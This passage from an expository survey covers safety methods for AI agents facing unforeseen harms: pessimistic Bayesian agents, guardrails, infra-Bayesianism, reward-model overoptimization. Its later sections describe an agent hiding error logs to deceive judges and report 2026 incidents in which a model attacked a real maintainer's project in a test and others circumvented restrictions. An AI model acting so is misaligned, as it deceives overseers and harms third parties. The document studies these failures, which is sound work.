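2. It ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps them from the top down until their probabilities add up to more than a fraction β.
3. It works out the expected reward of each policy in each model it has kept. The lowest figure is the policy's *pessimistic value*.
4. It finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
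5. It decides whether to let a *mentor* act instead. The mentor may be a person or a policy that people already trust. The agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate beats its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its own pessimistic value is zero, the lowest reward it considers possible.

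Suppose the cleaning robot has three models, which disagree about how often solvent harms the neighbours:

| Model | Probability of the model | Chance that solvent does harm | Value of solvent | Value of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −11 | 6 |

A robot that averages over the models values solvent at 6.4 and uses it. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic robot keeps A and B, whose probabilities add up to 0.9. Solvent's worst case is then 7, so this robot uses it too. With β = 0.95, it must also keep C, so solvent's worst case falls to −11 and the robot uses water.

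Without model C, the probabilities of A and B rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and solvent is worth at least 7 in both. No value of β makes the robot choose water, because the robot can only be pessimistic about models it has.

### Events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by using a far larger set of models. For the true model μ and any event E, let μ_E be a model that agrees with μ until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. If E is a robot's first use of solvent and the set includes μ_E, the robot has a model in which using solvent ends all future reward. This can make it cautious about solvent even if it has no concept of vapour.

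Their main safety theorem concerns the probability that the agent is never the first to make E happen. This probability is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of μ_E divided by w(μ). The theorem has several assumptions:

- The set contains the true model.
- The set also contains μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. A program must be able to tell within similar limits, from the agent's actions and observations, whether E has happened.
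- The rewards the agent actually receives always stay above some positive minimum.

The theorem lets the mentor cause E, so the designer must also trust the mentor not to.

The proof has three steps:

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so the evidence never changes the ratio of their probabilities.
2. The probability of the true model is unlikely ever to fall far below where it started. The chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its prior is at most 1/k.
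3. If μ_E has a probability above 1 − β, the agent must have kept it. Any policy that causes E now has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

The product c × w(μ) is the prior probability of μ_E. If this probability is 0.001 when E is "the robot uses solvent", a designer who wants to be 99% sure that the robot won't be the first to use solvent needs a β of at least 0.99999. More complicated events usually have lower prior probabilities, so they require a β even closer to 1.

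Such a robot would be wary of almost everything at first, including water, and would leave most of the work to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent deferring tends to zero over time, and that it eventually does at least about as well as the mentor.

The mentor has to avoid every danger but doesn't have to recognise it. But suppose the mentor is a human cleaner who hasn't heard of the vapour and uses solvent one day in a hundred. Once the cleaner has used it and the robot has received its usual reward, the evidence refutes the model in which solvent ruins everything. The robot may then use solvent far more often than the cleaner did. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however high β is. A quantilizer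 would at least limit how much more often the robot uses solvent.

### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea to check one action at a time. A *guardrail* estimates the probability that a proposed action will do harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. The true theory of the world is unknown, so the guardrail needs an upper limit on the probability of harm that probably holds under that theory.

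With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of harm under the true theory is never more than

max over theories of (probability of the theory now × chance of harm under it) / (δ × prior probability of the true theory).

This is because the chance of harm under the true theory equals a fraction whose numerator is that chance times the theory's current probability, and whose denominator is the theory's current probability. The numerator can't exceed the largest such product over all theories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the denominator never falls below δ times the true theory's prior.

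Suppose that C is true and that the probabilities in the robot's table are its current ones. The products are 0 for A, 0.006 for B and 0.02 for C, so the maximum is 0.02. With δ = 0.1, the bound depends on C's prior probability:

| Prior probability of the true theory | Bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 20 |
| 0 | None |

The real chance is 0.2. A bound of 1 or more gives no information, since no probability exceeds 1. The bound grows without limit as the true theory's prior goes to zero. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the designer also has to guess the denominator. Suppose C is missing and the designer wrongly assumes that the true theory began with a prior of 0.5. The calculation then gives 0.33 × 0.02 / 0.05, or about 0.13, which looks like a guarantee but is below the real chance.

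A tighter version uses the highest chance of harm predicted by any credible theory. A theory is credible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With α = 0.05, C is credible and the estimate is 0.2, which is exactly right. With α = 0.15, C is no longer credible and the estimate falls to 0.02. This version requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, so a very small prior requires a very small α. So many theories that predict a high chance of harm then count as credible that the guardrail rejects almost everything.

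Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. The payouts had 1,024 possible settings, and the researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked nearly every pull, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the chance of harm over all the theories. The true setting was always among the 1,024, so the experiment didn't test what happens when it is missing.

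While the records are accurate, the evidence also can't distinguish a theory about harm from a theory about *recorded* harm. If neighbours stop reporting headaches, the two theories will make different predictions, but by then the data will fit the theory about records better. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories and treating interference with the records as a harm in itself.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different danger, that a predictor might hide harms to further its own goal. They propose training it only to explain a fixed set of data, never rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. They argue that it would then be very unlikely to underestimate harm in a coordinated way. The argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. Whether the predictor's ideal beliefs would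 recognise the relevant hazards is, in their words, "not settled by our theorems", so the argument does not guarantee that it would recognise the danger of solvent vapour.

### Could the prior contain every possible world?

One way to avoid missing a model is to use a prior over every world that a computer program could simulate. Cohen and Hutter suggest this, and they consider the set of worlds large enough to make their assumption about the true model harmless. A program can simulate vapour drifting through a vent, so that model would be in the set even if nobody had thought of it.

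Demski and Garrabrant object that an agent inside the world can't hold such a prior. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, can consider every computable world because it is bigger than all of them and isn't computable. A cleaning robot, by contrast, is part of the building it cleans. An exact model of the building would have to include the robot and the robot's own model of the building, so the robot can't store even one.

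They object that a real agent has problems AIXI doesn't have, not just that AIXI is too slow to run, since an idealisation can still teach something. For example, an agent might have a compact and correct description of the world but be unable to work out what follows from it. The robot could know the chemistry of solvent and the layout of every duct but never calculate that vapour reaches the flat next door. Its decisions would then ignore the harm, even though its prior included it.

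According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI also believes that it acts on the world from outside and that nothing in the world can overwrite its policy. A robot with this belief wouldn't consider that the vapour might corrode its own processor.

Other agents add a further difficulty, because if two agents each consider only worlds simpler than themselves, at least one lacks a correct model of the other. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves a version of it with *reflective oracles*. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that use the same device, and they answer at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies them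 to agents that also predict themselves. These results answer part of the objection, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* describes the general problem as still open.

The more immediate obstacle is the amount of computation required. Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is intractable unless its set of models is very simple. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) makes the same criticism of an earlier method that relied on exact Bayesian updating. Bengio and colleagues hope that neural networks can learn to approximate the calculation, but an approximation covers only some of the models, and nobody can be sure that those include one with the vapour. The universal prior is therefore a good reply in theory, but in practice a designer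 still has to work with an incomplete set of models.

If the true model is missing, the pessimistic agent's guarantee fails at the second step of the proof, which requires the true model's probability to stay high enough. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, belief then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. Closeness here depends on how well a theory predicts the data as a whole, so a theory might count as closest by predicting shine and drying times very accurately while being wrong about the neighbours.

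### Safety without the true model

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* describes a simpler successor to the pessimistic agent that depends less on the true model. This agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of getting −L forever is enough to trigger this. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from it.

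The agent never causes a simple event before a mentor does, provided L is large enough. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the L required. The proof uses only the agent's prior over all computable worlds, which contains a disastrous variant of every model, and doesn't assume that the true world is in that prior. The results showing that the agent performs well and rarely defers do need this assumption, so if the true world is missing from the prior, the agent should be less useful but keep this protection.

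This is an improvement, but the prior is still uncomputable. The agent also avoids good novelties along with bad ones, and it might build a successor without this restraint.

### Infra-Bayesianism

An ordinary model has to give a probability for everything the agent might observe. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing on in 2020, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. If the agent has some basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it can still average over them in the ordinary way.

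For example, the robot might hypothesize that water harms the neighbours at most 1% of the time and solvent at most 20%. The hypothesis doesn't specify how the harm happens, and the rates may change from day to day or depend on the robot's habits. Water's worst case is 6 − 1 = 5 and solvent's is −11, so the robot uses water.

Suppose instead that the hypothesis puts no limit on the harm from either cleaner. The worst cases are then 6 − 100 = −94 for water and 9 − 100 = −91 for solvent, so the robot uses solvent. Planning for the worst helps only if the robot has information that makes one action's worst case better than another's. The reward must also include effects on the neighbours, because if it depends only on the floor, the robot makes the same wrong choice under every distribution in the set.

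An agent that responds to new evidence by updating each distribution separately and then planning for the worst case again might abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. To keep later choices consistent with the original plan, the infra-Bayesian update rule adds a constant to each distribution's score, equal to the reward expected in the situations that the evidence has ruled out.

"On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits" studies how fast such an agent can learn. An adversary secretly picks a hypothesis. In each round, the learner chooses an action and the adversary chooses any distribution that the hypothesis allows. The learner's *regret* is how far its total reward falls short of the best total it could have guaranteed by knowing the hypothesis. In one version with linear constraints, a polynomial-time learner keeps its regret to roughly the square root of the number of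 rounds.

Small changes to that version make the problem NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists. One such change replaces the ball of possible outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. Infra-Bayesianism relaxes the need for a complete model of how the world works, but this learner must still start with the full sets of actions, outcomes and hypotheses, and know the reward for each outcome.

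### Testing an infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the first working agents of this kind. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between two levers. The first lever's probability of paying out could change at every step within a range of 0.3 to 0.7, and the second's within a range of 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4.

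Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose the first lever. The comparison is weak because, as the researchers acknowledge, a Bayesian with evenly spread beliefs would also choose the second lever. The infra-Bayesian agent would also have stayed with the second lever even if the first had kept paying more, in case the higher payouts were a trap.

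Another test did involve learning. One lever paid out 30% of the time and the other 70%, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying lever also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents had a fixed initial belief about how common risky worlds were, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for whichever kind was worse. The results for agents that always chose the action that looked best were:

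| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better only when the Bayesian's initial belief was badly wrong. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret equaled the reward lost by pulling the worse lever 99 times. A designer has to decide whether that loss is acceptable, as it might be for an agent that works near people.

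All the agents knew that a lever might be trapped, so the test was about misjudging the probability of a known danger. An infra-Bayesian agent with no risky worlds in its set would also have pulled the trapped lever. The researchers also limited their agents to small sets of hypotheses and to problems in which an action doesn't affect later situations.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers can also prove in advance that a system is safe in every situation that a model allows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches, each with three parts. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability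 of failure.

They write that the world model need not be "complete", since the detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. But their definition requires it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the dangers where feasible. The cleaning robot's model can leave out the air if the specification is "the floor stays dry", but it has to include anything that could harm anybody if the specification is "nobody comes to harm". A broad specification is easy to write, but the hazards then have to be listed in the world model. If the model omits solvent vapour, the verifier can correctly prove that solvent is safe in the model.

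One example in the paper is a household robot. Its specification includes cleaning rooms and ensuring that no one is harmed. Its world model covers home layouts, the tasks and the limits on the robot's behaviour. The example is only a brief sketch, but nothing in it would lead a designer to think of solvent vapour.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5:

| Level | World model |
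|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against known ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that engineers have proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

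Even level 4 might miss the vapour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Level 5 avoids this problem for rules about the system's own output, such as "Never send the command to open the solvent", which can hold in any world. But somebody needs a reason to forbid solvent before they would write that rule.

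One proposal for people and other complex systems is to list a range of possible behaviours without probabilities and have the verifier check each one, much as an infra-Bayesian agent would. For example, the model could allow the neighbours to open or close a vent at any time. This covers unpredictable behaviour well, but only if the model includes the things that people might act on, such as the vent.

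They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- **The model can include doubt about itself.** If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is really safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001 a day, a year's guarantee falls to 69%. But the designer has to estimate ε, which is as hard to justify as the probability of a catch-all.
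- **A dangerous AI would need good models too.** If an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This is a reasonable point about an AI that sets out to seize power. It is weaker for side effects, since a robot can clean floors very well without predicting what happens next door.
- **Every approach relies on assumptions about the world.** A world model at least makes them explicit.

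The last reply seems the strongest. An expert who audits the model can ask why it leaves out air, which is harder to do when a system's assumptions are implicit in its training data. In the self-driving car example, monitors also check the model's assumptions while the car is driving and switch to a simpler backup system if an assumption fails. The cleaning robot could do the same if its model included the assumption that nobody in the building feels ill. A complaint would then stop the robot before anyone knew about the vapour, but only after someone had developed a headache.

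## Language models trained on human judgments, from 2022

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a language model to write answers of the kind people prefer. Nobody has to give the model a table of outcomes or a list of features. Unknown outcomes can still be a problem, though, because the training depends on which answers people compared and on what those people knew.

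### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A person can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the judges' choices as closely as possible. If three in four judges prefer A to B, the best fit makes r(A) larger than r(B) by ln 3, or about 1.1. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly.

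The network can score any text, so its list is complete in the sense that it includes every answer the language model could write. But the score for an answer unlike any that the judges compared is an extrapolation, and it looks the same as a score backed by thousands of comparisons.

The judges' knowledge also limits what the scores can reflect. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clean a floor, and judges compare an answer that recommends water with one that recommends a solvent whose vapour would make the neighbours ill. Judges who don't know about the vapour choose solvent 80% of the time, which puts its score 1.39 above water's. If 5% of judges know about the vapour and always choose water, solvent still wins 76% of the comparisons and leads by 1.15. It stays ahead until more than three in eight judges know. Each comparison records which answer a judge prefers but not by how much,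 so a vote against solvent because it would make the neighbours ill counts the same as a vote against its smell.

### What happens when a model chases the score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise a language model's answers for high scores before the answers get worse. Human judgments were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then used a smaller model's scores to select answers or to train the language model, and checked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

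The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original. The gold scores fitted these formulas:

- for best-of-N sampling, d × (α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-N reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

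Larger reward models delayed the fall. More comparisons generally helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Random error in the small model can't easily explain the fall. If its score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the small model's but would never turn down. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be answers outside the range the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They liken this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy that leaves out some things people value. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it separately.

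Fresh comparisons should help, because they train the reward model on the new kinds of answer. Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by β × d × ln k if developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round sum to d.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in the true score, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, so the problem occurs even without a separate reward model. Smaller language models relied more on simple features such as length.

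### Answers that nobody compared

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the average gain over the original model is at most

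σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The number of comparisons enters the formula because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In this mathematical model, the comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the best estimate for each of the others is the overall average. The language model can gain only by choosing well among the compared responses, and the best response in a group improves slowly as the group grows. If every response suits every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit from about 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

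The formula also suggests how far training should go. If one response in a thousand suits a given prompt, 300,000 comparisons justify a divergence of about 6 nats, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 nats more. Training past the justified divergence mostly fits the language model to errors in the score.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation and still fit well when the labels were noisy. The close fit is somewhat surprising because real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones, which the theory represents only through p.

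In this theory, though, an unfamiliar response is on average as good as a typical one, so ignorance may make the developer miss an improvement but doesn't cause a disaster. An answer that leads someone to fill the neighbours' flat with vapour is a different kind of problem, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes provably tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. They argue that this applies to any objective that current industrial training produces. Their remedy is to limit the AI's capabilities by the right amount, which can avoid the catastrophe and still give valuable results. The result assumes a fixed objective, but developers who keep collecting judgments can change the objective,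 at least if they notice the harm in time.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

All these experiments treat the gold model's labels as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels can also differ from what people want, a second source of error that their set-up doesn't capture. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the mistake.

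*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this situation mathematically. The judge sees an observation, such as a video or a log, and has a belief about which sequences of events could have produced it. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the judge reads the log. The agent can discard error messages during the installation, so an empty log may mean that everything worked or that the agent hid an error.

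Suppose, in a simplified version with illustrative numbers, that a working installation is worth 5 and a failed one −5. The judge rates what they see by its average value over the explanations they have in mind:

| What happens | Log | Real value | Rating if the judge thinks 10% of empty logs hide an error | Rating if the judge has never heard of hiding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works | Empty | 5 | 4 | 5 |
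| Installation fails, error shown | Error | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | Empty | −5 | 4 | 5 |

Training on either judge's ratings rewards the agent for hiding errors. The suspicious judge is only slightly better protected, since the agent gains 9 by hiding a failure from that judge and 10 by hiding it from the unaware one. But the suspicious judge can ask for the full record, while the unaware judge has no reason to. A judge who rates the cleaning robot from a video of a shining floor is in the same position, except that the robot hasn't hidden anything.

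*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what the judge believes and interpreting the feedback accordingly. For example, the developer may know that the suspicious judge rates visible failures at −5 and believes that one empty log in ten hides a failure. If this judge rates an empty log at 4, the value v of a working installation must satisfy 0.9v + 0.1 × (−5) = 4, so v = 5. The developer can then reward real successes with 5 and penalise hidden failures with −5.

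The same reasoning can correct for a judge's unawareness. A rating of 9 for the shining floor is a rating of "clean, neighbours well", because the judge took it for granted that the neighbours were well. The value of "clean, neighbours ill" has to come from other judgments, such as the many that people have made about illness. With this method, the judge doesn't need to know that vapour reaches the neighbours, but whoever models the judge has to know this and know that the judge doesn't.

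### Harms that the AI doesn't foresee

A capable AI might have information about its output that its judges lack, and much research on oversight tries to give them access to it. With that access, judges would find the hidden error in the log, but they would still miss a harm that the AI doesn't predict either.

Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines misalignment as an AI system *knowingly* causing harm that its developer didn't intend. "Knowingly" here includes acting on a bias that works like an instinct. If the AI didn't know that its output would cause harm, the paper calls the harm a *mistake*. Its example is an agent that runs a power grid, doesn't realise that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out by overloading it. By this definition, a robot that causes harm because it has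 never heard of solvent vapour also makes a mistake.

The strategy leaves mistakes out of its scope. Shah and colleagues argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI. They accept that this is partly because they set a high bar for "severe". They also list four remedies:

- make the AI more capable
- keep it out of situations with extreme stakes
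- check its actions with a separate safety shield
- deploy it in stages

The first and third work only if the AI or the shield gets information about the danger. The other two don't require anyone to have anticipated it. If the owner tries the robot in one building before sending it to a thousand, the vapour harms fewer people before someone complains. Staged deployment works less well against harms that appear slowly, such as those from lead paint.

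### The incidents of 2026

The distinction between harms an AI knows about and harms it doesn't can be hard to apply to a real case. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

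This looks at first like a mistake, because the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation in a simulation with no internet access. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary that the model used as its memory of earlier work. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the situation.

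With about four additions, the model answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

The model's knowledge therefore included the harm. An agent that is merely unaware of a harm should change course when told about it, provided it cares about such harms at all. The cleaning robot, for example, switches to water once it learns about the vapour and gives illness its proper value. Mythos 5 continued even though it had the relevant facts, and a direct prohibition changed its behaviour far more than those facts had.

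Inattention may explain some of the behaviour. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. But a model that had simply overlooked the harm should have done better with 16 reminders. Mythos 5 also tended to explain away the evidence. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for a coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

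Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion helps complete the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already attributed the summer's incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. If that is right, a longer list of possible harms wouldn't have prevented the incidents.

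The evidence has some weak points. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, but only three showed a clear gap between words and actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. One newer model, Opus 5.5, stopped attacking, perhaps partly because it suspected a test of its alignment. A model's answer to a separate question also shows only that it could recognise the harm, which doesn't prove that it had the harm in mind while it worked.

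Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude got around restrictions on data or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. A model that works around a restriction has usually noticed it. Submitting the form could have been an oversight, but Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't easily tell.

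### Can a model widen its overseers' awareness?

A language model is trained on far more text than any one judge has read, including safety data on solvents, so its answers could easily describe possibilities that the judge doesn't know about. If an answer includes "use water, because solvent vapour can travel through a shared vent", every judge who reads it learns about the vapour before choosing. The reward model can then learn to score such warnings highly, even if none of the judges had thought of the risk beforehand.

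The AISI experiments are somewhat encouraging because most of the models consistently recognised the harm when asked. They also suggest asking a copy of the model that isn't doing the task. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, a monitor at Anthropic would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

But the investigators asked about a harm that they already had in mind. An overseer who has never heard of solvent vapour can't ask whether it will reach the neighbours, and can only ask an open question such as "What could go wrong?" The model may then return fifty hazards, some of them invented, and a judge who can't check them may reward the longest list. A second model could check them, but if it learned from the same text, it will probably have many of the same gaps. Both models could warn about solvent vapour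 today because somebody discovered the danger and wrote it down. For a new, untested chemical, they might still suggest measuring the air next door if their training had rewarded such suggestions.
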